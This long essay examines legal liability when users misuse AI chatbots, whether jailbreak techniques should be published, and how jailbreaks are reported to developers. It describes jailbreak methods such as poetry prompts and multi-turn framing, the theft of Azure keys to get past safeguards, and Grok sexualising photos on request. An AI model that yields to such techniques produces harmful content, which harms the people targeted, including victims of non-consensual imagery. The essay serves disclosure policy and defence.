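The Raines' case was not close to a jury trial in 2026. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court joined it on 3 February with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge was assigned. OpenAI supported joining the cases, but the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the new judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs.

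#### Is a chatbot a product?

The misuse defence is part of product liability law, and OpenAI disputes that this law applies to ChatGPT. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over another teenager's death, ruled that the chatbot service Character.AI was a product. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that she was also not persuaded that its replies were protected speech, because nobody intended them to express a message.

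OpenAI took the opposite position in three suits about a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court on 25 November to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

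The company has a serious argument against liability. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes two people who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide to wild mushrooms. An American appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because authors who feared such claims would stop writing about anything risky. FIRE expects developers to react the same way and block useful answers about medicines or household repairs.

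The comparison is most persuasive when a chatbot gives the same fact to anyone who asks. It is less so for the Raine case, because the complaint concerns months of personal conversation with one user and how OpenAI designed the system to respond to him, whereas a mushroom guide cannot detect a reader's distress. FIRE itself accepts that chatbots that act as companions or take actions in the world may need different treatment from those that only provide information.

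### When the user is the defendant

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that members had collected login keys belonging to paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, used them to reach image generators, and altered the service's behavior to get past its safeguards. They then sold access, with instructions for making harmful images. The results included sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

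Microsoft relied on American laws against hacking, circumventing copyright protection and racketeering. The court let the company seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to protect criminal investigations.

This case was easier than most jailbreak cases would be because people who use someone else's key have no right to be on the system, whatever they type. A customer who jailbreaks a model through a paid account has broken a contract, but has not clearly accessed the system without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to look up certain information does not violate the main federal hacking law by doing so for a forbidden purpose.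 The decision makes it harder to treat every breach of a website's rules as a crime, but it leaves much unsettled, including the liability of researchers who test models in good faith.

Users did not need stolen keys to sexualise photographs with Grok. From late December 2025, people on X replied to pictures of women, and sometimes of children, and asked Grok to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

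Musk and X held users responsible, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including a permanent ban. The law partly supports them. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one to be created, so writing a prompt can be a crime. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including artificial ones.

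But regulators thought the companies might be liable as well as the users. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. California's attorney general announced one of xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. Ofcom and the Commission were examining whether X had met its own duties, such as assessing the feature's risks before releasing it.

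Misuse is a poor defence in a product case over Grok's image edits, because users were making the obvious use of a tool that edits photographs on request, on a network full of photographs of strangers. X also showed that it could do something about the problem when it announced technical measures in mid-January to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. A claimant would ask why those measures were not in place in December.

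### What terms of service can and cannot shift

A contract between a company and its customer can forbid jailbreaking, let the company close an account, limit what a business customer may recover for lost profits, and require disputes to go to a particular court. That last provision became important in January 2026, when Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring any claim there, which would change where the dispute is heard but not the facts of what Grok did.

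Contracts have much less effect on liability for serious injury. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. California's Civil Code voids contracts that excuse people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to others or violations of law. Children in California can also cancel most of their contracts, which weakens any defence that depends on a 16-year-old's promise to obey the terms.

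The terms also do not bind people who never agreed to them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suits over their deaths allege that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate sued in federal court and hers in California state court. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, because whether ChatGPT's design caused her death may be a separate question from whether it caused his.

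OpenAI may argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT. His mother's estate can reply that she sent none of the prompts and accepted none of the terms. The women whose photographs Grok altered also sent none of the prompts, and they accepted its terms only if they have accounts.

Many companies add an indemnity, a clause under which the user promises to repay the company if someone else sues it over the user's conduct. The company is still liable to the person who sues, and the clause only gives it a claim against the user. If a court orders the company to pay £50,000 and the user has £2,000, the company bears most of the loss even if the clause is valid.

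Unlike a contract, a warning can change the facts. Riehl had read that ChatGPT made mistakes, which affected what he could reasonably believe. The warning helped to prevent defamation from occurring, so OpenAI did not need a clause in its terms to excuse it from liability.

### Foreseeable misuse under the EU's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

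A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is meant for. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, for example by children. The preamble also states that a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect.

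Every large developer has seen many users reword a refused question or claim to be writing a story, so a court could easily call these tactics foreseeable. It would be harder to call an attack foreseeable if a specialist spent three weeks and thousands of dollars on it and only a specialist could use it. The directive does not distinguish between these cases, so courts will have to decide which attacks count as foreseeable.

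Liability also depends on who is injured. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the injured person stays the same. The preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If the injured person's own fault contributed, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. Suppose a man jailbreaks a household assistant, which then wrecks his heating system and his neighbour's. If the weakness he exploited made the assistant defective, the neighbour can recover the whole loss from the company, but the man may get little or nothing.

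A company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It might have covered the weakness exposed by the Icaro poems until the researchers published their results. A developer that still controls a model through updates cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared after release, if the defect came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update.

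The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It would not cover the harm to Walters's reputation or the use of GEMA's lyrics. It would cover the humiliation of someone whose photograph Grok had sexualised only if that humiliation led to a recognised medical condition. Claimants have to rely on other laws for the harms it excludes.

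### Common ground and conflicts

| Case | What the user did | Effect on the company's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Asked an ordinary question | None, and the airline lost |
| Walters | Kept asking after a refusal, and did not believe the answer | His disbelief helped OpenAI win |
| GEMA | Asked simply for lyrics | None, and OpenAI lost, subject to appeal |
| The New York Times | Made many targeted attempts, according to OpenAI | Disputed |
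| Raine | Got round safeguards, according to OpenAI | Disputed |

No court in the three decided cases treated the user's prompt as enough, by itself, to excuse the company. OpenAI won against Walters because the reader did not believe the output, there was no evidence of fault, and Walters had suffered no loss. The effort behind a prompt also matters. In the Munich case, simple prompts were evidence that the model had determined the output, while in a product liability case they would be evidence that the company should have expected such prompts.

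The cases conflict most clearly over warnings. The Georgia court gave them great weight, whereas the tribunal in British Columbia did not expect a customer to check a second page of the same website. The facts explain some of the difference, because Riehl had the real document and Moffatt had only what the airline said. But a court that followed the European directive's approach would first consider the safety people are entitled to expect, and then the warning.

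Courts also disagree on how to classify a chatbot's reply. Judge Cason applied rules made for publishers, the Munich court considered whether the model contained a copy, and the Florida judge in the Character.AI case treated the chatbot as a product. The classification affects how much the user's conduct can help the company's defence. A publisher can argue that the reader was sceptical, and a manufacturer can argue that the user misused the product in an extraordinary way, but neither argument helps a company that has already made an unlawful copy.

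OpenAI's arguments are also hard to reconcile with each other. It told the Georgia court that nobody can predict and prevent every mistake a language model might make, which is a reason not to call each mistake negligent. In the Raine case, it called a kind of use unforeseeable even though its own terms mention that use by name. Every jailbreak reported to a developer makes that claim harder to defend.

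## Should jailbreak techniques be published?

If a jailbreak prompt was online for a year before someone was harmed, the model's developer can hardly argue in court that the jailbreak was unforeseeable. Publication can therefore help victims, but it can also help people who want to cause harm. In the office case, Sam posted Anna's jailbreak without considering either effect. A more careful person who found a jailbreak would have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

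### Four levels of disclosure

The least a finder can reveal is that a flaw exists. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in the safety report for its model GPT-5.6 that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, but it did not explain how they worked.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also name only the general class of technique. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over several turns of conversation, names the kinds of framing that worked but withholds the exact wording, which other researchers can request from the author. The author did not notify the companies involved because the class was already well known. That is a weak reason, since a company may know that a class of jailbreak exists without knowing that its current model is still vulnerable to it.

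Aggregate results show how often a technique works and on which models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then disguised by eleven known techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from about 11 percent to about 19 percent. The team reports which families of technique worked best but lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the prompts, templates and code, partly to stop developers from training models to pass the test.

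The most detailed disclosures include working prompts. JailbreakBench, an open collection of jailbreak prompts and tests, publishes them so that researchers can compare attacks and defences.

| What the finder reveals | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw's existence | A reason to investigate and to limit what the model can do | A reason to keep looking |
| Its general class | A direction for tests and repairs | A direction for their own attempts |
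| Aggregate results | A way to compare models and set priorities | A guide to the weakest models |
| Working prompts | A way to repeat the test exactly | A tool they can use at once |

The difference between describing a class of jailbreaks and publishing a working prompt depends on how much skill it takes to get from one to the other. A general description of how to pick a lock is of little use without practice. But if a jailbreak needs almost no skill, describing its class may reveal most of what the prompt would.

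### The case for publication

Locksmiths argued about disclosing security flaws before programmers did. Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American who picked famous British locks in London in 1851, defended open discussion of their weaknesses on the grounds that burglars already knew more than he could teach them.

Programmers took the same position in the 1990s. Software companies often ignored private reports of flaws, so some people began posting the details on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with code that exploited them. This practice is called full disclosure. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" and complained that it had armed the people who wrote destructive worms. Many security specialists came to prefer coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline.

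Hobbs's point is also the first argument for publishing jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes JailbreakBench, defends its collection of jailbreak prompts by arguing that most attack code is already public, so malicious users can already produce such prompts. This is a good reason to publish old techniques but a weaker reason to publish a new prompt, because having a tool that searches for jailbreaks is different from having a jailbreak that currently works on a particular model.

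Publication can also pressure a company to fix a flaw. Engineers can put off a private report when they have other work, but a public one may drive customers away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If so, publication may sometimes be the only way to alert the company.

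Companies can be pressed to fix flaws without anyone publishing working prompts. On 16 October 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated an iPhone jailbreak, which on a phone means removing the maker's restrictions on software. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026), Calif has not published the technical details, and Apple fixed most of the flaws in an update on 26 October. The case shows that a company can act without the public seeing the method, though it doesn't prove that the demonstration hastened the repair, since Apple may already have been working on it.

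Replication is a better argument for releasing the prompts themselves. In the MLCommons tests, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including real robustness, a failure to understand the disguised request, and mistakes by the automated judges. Readers can't test these explanations without the prompts. Controlled access solves part of the problem, but it lets an organisation choose who checks its work.

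Developers can also use published prompts as training examples. A large company doesn't need publication for this, because whoever finds the prompts can send them privately. But people who find jailbreaks may not think to contact a university group that releases an open-weight model, or developers who build products on other companies' models.

Users also have an interest in disclosure. A business that learns its assistant is easy to jailbreak can disconnect the assistant from company email until the flaw is fixed. To do that, it needs to know that the flaw exists and perhaps which models have it, but not the prompt. Much of the case for publication therefore supports the less detailed levels of disclosure. Only replication and shared training material clearly require working prompts, and a finder can sometimes make both possible without posting anything publicly.

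### The case against

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His typology includes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus; idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details; and attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing attention to something people could already have found. A working jailbreak is a data hazard. The general idea that a certain style of writing defeats safeguards is an idea hazard, and a headline about it may also be an attention hazard.

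A jailbreak is an unusually easy hazard to pass on. An attacker who reads about a software flaw usually has to write a program to exploit it, and someone who reads about a virus needs a laboratory. Someone who finds a working prompt only has to paste it, as many people in Zeng and colleagues' chat logs did. (A jailbroken reply may still be useless to a person without the skill to act on it, as the novices in the Cambridge laboratory found.)

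Publication is also permanent. A person who regrets posting a prompt can delete the post but not the copies others have saved. If the prompt works on an open-weight model, it will keep working on every copy people have already downloaded.

Developers also cannot count on fully fixing a jailbreak. A programmer can fix a missing check in a program by adding it, but a jailbreak is usually only one of many wordings that the training failed to cover. Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever fully dealt with a class of attack that researchers published in 2023. Even after a developer blocks a published prompt, the prompt may therefore give readers a good starting point for finding another that works.

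### Shevlane and Dafoe on whether software's rules carry over

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 started a debate in which both the company and its critics drew heavily on computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

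In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that both sides had borrowed these ideas too readily. They asked whether a given publication helps attackers more than defenders, and listed the factors that determine the answer.

Two factors determine how much an attacker gains from publication. One is counterfactual possession, the chance that the attacker would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from other attackers. The other is the attacker's capacity to absorb and apply it, which depends on whether attackers will read and understand the publication and how much else they need. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Ready-made code widens this zone to include people with very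 little skill.

Publishing a warning likewise does little good for defenders who already know about the danger or can't act on it. Its value also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be spread. Software does well on the last two. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw, and an automatic update delivers it.

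These conditions failed in 2003, when a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom of his own field, but the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with ones that had no master key.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI would often resemble the locks. They described criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publishing.

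Jailbreaks fall between Shevlane and Dafoe's two cases because each one involves two weaknesses. The first is in the model's safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own computers can change these for every customer at once, much as it would update a website. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's classifier. The second weakness is in whatever the attacker uses the model against, such as people who trust a well-written email. The developer can't repair this one, though it matters less if the safeguards hold. With an open-weight model, the developer can't repair the safeguards either, so Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts apply more strongly.

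Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing a finding changes nothing if a rival is expected to publish it next month. They would have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise ten teams could each publish because they expect the other nine to. Researchers can still consider what criminals already know. If a prompt has circulated on crime forums for months, withholding it mostly keeps it from defenders.

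### A worked illustration

Arithmetic can show how these considerations trade off. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a jailbreak causes harm H each day once attackers have it. If the finder publishes it, every attacker has it, and the developer, under pressure, fixes it in 10 days. If the finder reports it privately, the fix takes 60 days, and there is a probability p that attackers have it anyway during that time.

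Publication causes 10 days of full harm, or 10H. Secrecy causes 60 days of harm multiplied by p, the chance that attackers have the technique, or 60pH. The two are equal when p is one sixth, or about 17 percent, and publication does less expected harm than the private report only when p is higher.

If the finder reports the jailbreak privately but sets a date for publishing it, and this makes the developer finish the fix in 30 days, the harm falls to 30pH.

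| Choice | Days to fix | Expected harm if p = 0.1 | Expected harm if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 10 | 10H | 10H |
| Report privately, no deadline | 60 | 6H | 18H |
| Report privately, with a deadline | 30 | 3H | 9H |

Publishing after a deadline is the best option in both columns. Compared with secrecy, it halves the time that attackers who already have the technique can use it, and it doesn't reveal the technique to other attackers. Immediate publication would be better if p were above one third.

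A deadline works only if the developer meets it. Suppose that at p = 0.3 the developer misses the date, the finder publishes, and the repair takes another 10 days. The total harm is 9H for the first 30 days plus 10H for the next 10, or 19H, which is worse than either of the other choices. If q is the probability of a missed deadline, the expected harm is 9H + 10qH. This is lower than the harm from publishing at once only if the developer misses fewer than one deadline in ten.

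If no fix is possible, publication causes harm of H a day indefinitely, while secrecy causes pH a day. By this measure, publication is worse whenever p is even slightly below 1, because it can't shorten the period of harm.

An iPhone flaw published in 2026 comes close to this case. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026) reports that the security firm Paradigm Shift published an attack on the first code that certain iPhones run at startup. Apple built that code into the chips, so no software update can change it. RBC-Ukraine's *Проблема у самому чипі* reports that the affected phones date from 2018 and 2019, that an attacker needs to connect a cable, and that reaching encrypted files requires exploiting further flaws. It adds that companies that sell phone-cracking tools to police forces probably already had similar methods. Publication gave those companies little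 because their p was near 1, but p was much lower for a thief who had never heard of the flaw. Publication also warned owners that they would have to replace their phones to be safe, and that benefit is not included in the model.

### What the model leaves out

Using a single p treats all attackers alike, although they differ in skill and money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own account of its comparison, reports differences in cost that suggest p also varies between models. A new universal jailbreak could change a great deal for a model that withstood every attack, but one more for Grok 4.5, which was cheap to break, changes little.

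p also changes over time, because other people may find the technique and those who know it may accidentally reveal it. If p starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 0.5 over the 60 days, it averages 0.3 and the expected harm from secrecy is 18H, even though secrecy looked like the better choice on the first day.

Another assumption of the model is that a fix ends the harm. Suppose it removes only 90 percent, and the rest continues for as long as attackers know the technique. At p = 0.3, publication causes 10H of harm before the fix and 0.1H a day afterward, for a total of 45.5H over a year. Secrecy causes 18H before the fix and 0.03H a day afterward, or about 27H over the year, provided that the secret holds. An imperfect fix can therefore make secrecy less harmful than publication. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether an effective solution exists matters in practice.

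H may change, because a famous jailbreak attracts people who would never have looked for one. A hurried fix also has drawbacks, such as the extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5.

The model also leaves out most of the benefits of openness, such as what other developers learn, what users do with a warning, and whether researchers can check each other's results. It counts only the harm from one jailbreak, so it can't show whether regular publication would make companies build better safeguards from the start. Advocates of full disclosure base much of their case on that effect, which is also the hardest to measure.

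### Icaro Lab and the withheld poems

Icaro Lab published three of the four levels. Its paper reports the weakness, identifies poetry as the class of technique, and gives success rates for 25 models. It withholds the poems and prints a harmless imitation about a baker and a cake instead.

The lab described the poems in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Prandi, one of the researchers, told The Verge that they were too dangerous to release and also, as Landymore reports, something "that almost everybody can do". In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the team says that writing one is "probably easier than one might think", and gives this as its reason for caution. Prandi's colleague Pierucci told DW that the researchers themselves had only limited literary ability.

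If almost anyone can write a poem that jailbreaks a model, withholding the finished poems protects fewer people than it seems to. The lab had already released the idea, which by its own account was most of what an attacker needed. A leak would then help only the few people who can paste a poem but couldn't write one.

Ease is still some reason for caution. More people can use a technique that takes no expertise, so H is larger as well. Also, p is the chance that attackers would use the method without the publication, not the chance that they could. Before November 2025, many people were able to write a verse to a chatbot, but few had thought of it as an attack. But this argument counts at least as much against announcing the class of attack as against printing the poems, and the lab announced the class publicly.

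The finished poems did have some extra value. The ones the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for a larger set of requests that a model had turned into verse. The two sets contained different requests, so the comparison is rough. But if the attempts were independent, someone who tried two of the weaker poems would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so withholding the better set would slow that person down by only about one attempt.

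The lab's treatment of the companies is easier to defend. According to Fanatical Futurist's *New research finds AI guardrails can be broken using poetry* (2026), a repost of an article in The Guardian, the researchers contacted every company before publishing and offered to share all their data. By late November 2025, only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study. Meta, whose two models gave harmful replies to 70 percent of the poems, declined to comment to the newspaper.

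Within days, TechYes' *AI chatbots can be wooed into crimes with poetry*, a repost of the interview in The Verge, reported that the lab had also informed the police because the nature of some of the material required it. Prandi said that some companies had not responded and that the others did not seem too concerned. He guessed that the companies received several such warnings every day.

If nobody acts on a private report, the 60-day period in the worked example does not begin, p stays the same, and a fix comes no sooner. In this case, the companies could start work without the lab's poems, because they knew what to test from the published description and could write their own poems. This weakens the argument that the lab had to release its poems to get a fix.

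Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who has long defended full disclosure, disagreed with the decision to withhold the examples. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, he wrote that the researchers "should release their data". He gives no further argument in the post, but the case for replication supports him. Without the 20 handwritten poems, outsiders can't judge whether each one preserved the dangerous request, or whether the automated judges were right to count the replies as harmful.

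A reader's comment under the post reports a harsher criticism from the writer David Gerard, who considers the paper marketing and thinks its finding is nothing new because all language models can be jailbroken. Most of the paper's authors have links to DexAI, a company that sells services in AI ethics and safety. This commercial interest is a good reason to have the result checked independently, though it does not make the result false. Secrecy makes such a check harder. Calling a discovery too dangerous to publish is also good publicity, whatever the motive.

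The lab could have answered both critics by giving the poems to independent researchers under conditions like MLCommons's. Its aggregate results were enough for some other purposes. MLex reports that the researchers considered leading companies' safeguards inadequate under the EU's AI Act, though the European Commission could not enforce the relevant rules until August 2026. A regulator that takes such a claim seriously can ask for the prompts in confidence.

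Fanatical Futurist also mentions the lab's plan to hold a public poetry challenge, which seems inconsistent with the lab's caution. Entrants would practise the skill that the lab thought too dangerous to demonstrate. The organisers could reduce the risk by collecting entries privately and testing them on the lab's own account, so that the public wouldn't see which poems worked.

### Pliny's unpublished jailbreak

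Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, became known for posting working prompts soon after companies released new AI systems. In July 2026 he claimed to have a universal jailbreak but, unusually for him, withheld it. Under the model, one possible reason is that a universal jailbreak has a high H because it makes many kinds of harmful request work. If it was also difficult to find, p was low, and a high H and a low p both count against publishing.

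Withholding the July prompt also made the claim hard to check. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Pliny claimed in June to have bypassed the safeguards of the newly released Fable 5, and that he published what he described as its system prompt. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and it did not confirm that the system prompt was authentic. The two sides disagreed about what even public examples showed, and readers had less evidence for judging the July claim.

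Other results from that summer do not settle whether Pliny's claim is true. FAR.AI tried documented techniques on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and broke neither, but this is little evidence against the claim because those techniques would not have included a prompt he kept to himself. The AI Security Institute's results show that skilled people could find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, a leading model, which makes a claim like his plausible but does not confirm it.

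Withholding a jailbreak is responsible only if someone is working on a fix. If the finder neither publishes nor reports it, the expected harm is pH a day and continues indefinitely. At p = 0.3, the total exceeds the expected harm of immediate publication after 34 days, so staying silent for longer than that is worse than publishing on the first day. A finder who has reported the prompt to the developer has much more reason to stay silent.

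Jailbreakers may have a reputational reason to keep a prompt private, since they can get attention for announcing a discovery without the risk that someone will test the prompt and find that it doesn't work. Withholding the prompt isn't evidence that Pliny's claim was false, because an honest finder who wanted to protect the public would do the same.

A finder can make such a claim easier to check without releasing the prompt. For example, they can post a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the prompt that does not in practice reveal its wording. If the finder later publishes the prompt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed when the hash was posted. The hash does not show that the prompt worked, because any text has one. To show that, the finder has to let an independent tester run the prompt and report which models it worked on and how many kinds of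 harmful request it got them to answer.

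## How are jailbreaks reported, and where does reporting fail?

Someone who finds a jailbreak and decides not to post it still needs a way to report it to the people who can fix it. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped people report ordinary software flaws, and it accepts reports about any company's products. No route for reporting jailbreaks is as well established. Each developer sets its own rules, and several exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

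### How CERT/CC handles a software flaw

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program for video calls. Coordinated disclosure through CERT/CC would usually go like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the company that makes the program. If she gets nowhere, she sends CERT/CC a report with evidence, such as a demonstration of the flaw.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor, few people use the program, or its own staff are too busy.
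3. CERT/CC contacts the company and sets a publication date, normally 45 days after its first attempt to make contact. If it first writes on 1 March, the date is 15 April.
4. The company develops a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. They warn other companies whose products contain the same code and, if possible, give them the patch privately.
5. CERT/CC or the company assigns the flaw a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. In early April, CERT/CC sends the company and the researcher a draft of its public notice.
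6. On 15 April, CERT/CC publishes the notice, which describes the flaw and tells users how to get the patch or protect themselves without one.

If the company never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes anyway. The centre announced this rule in October 2000, as Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC argues that a deadline shorter than 45 days would not help, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It defends having a deadline at all because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often publish to force the company to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard.

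The researcher gives up very little by reporting, because CERT/CC treats her as the owner of the information and lets her publish it whenever she likes. It warns her to check whether she has signed a confidentiality agreement that would prevent her from publishing.

Much of this would work for jailbreaks, especially the warnings to other companies, since dozens of products may use the same model. The demand for evidence is harder to apply because, while a demonstration that a video-call program crashes is harmless to read, a demonstration that a model explains how to make a weapon may contain the explanation. Whoever receives such reports needs secure storage and staff with permission to read them.

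### What the developers offer

Anthropic has several routes for reporting jailbreaks, with very different terms. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts get free access to a test version of its latest model and filters, and a set of harmful questions to try on it. Anthropic grades the replies by an internal rubric and at its sole discretion.

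Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that they took part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic, however, may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit.

In July 2026, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting programmes for companies. The channel pays nothing, but its terms are much looser. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers.

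The third route is e-mail. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers ordinary security flaws, such as ways to break into the company's servers, and excludes adversarial testing of its models. In the same document, Anthropic invites people to e-mail it about jailbreaks in enough detail for its staff to reproduce them.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 essay, OpenAI also runs a bounty for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons, with an application process and an NDA that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes those companies have.

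*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google excludes only one of its four categories of prompt attack from its vulnerability programme, and sends that category, forbidden content, to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two, the thumbs-down button under a reply and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button gave them no acknowledgement and no way to follow what happened next, and Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither had room to explain a method that works on hundreds of different requests.

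| Route | Who can use it | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber channel | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, e-mail | Anyone | No terms specific to jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Only with consent |
| Google, feedback in the product | Any user | No agreement to sign |
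| SpaceXAI, e-mail | Anyone | No agreement to sign |

In 2024, when Anthropic first opened its jailbreak bounty to selected applicants, it was already inviting others to report weapons jailbreaks by e-mail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's conclusion that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to disclose such a jailbreak safely is therefore too strong if it means that nobody will accept the report. It is more accurate if "safely" includes legal protection, which an invitation to write does not provide.

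### The report that xAI did not answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful replies, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

One unanswered message isn't enough to tell how often xAI ignores reports, and the company may have fixed the flaw without telling him. But someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing doesn't know whether anyone is working on a fix, so they can't judge how long to keep quiet. The Icaro researchers had similar trouble that autumn with most of the companies they contacted.

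Having contacts at AI companies helps only partly. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release, and he knows people at many of these companies. He says they listen, but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to fix it and do not guarantee that they will. Developers also have a reason to underrate the flaws outsiders report, because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing.

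Both authors work in the field they want to reform. FAR.AI's clients include OpenAI, and Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. The paid, year-round programmes they propose would bring money and recognition to people like them. They also know from experience how these channels work. Readers can check some of their claims, such as the terms of Anthropic's NDA, against the company's pages.

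### Reasons for secrecy

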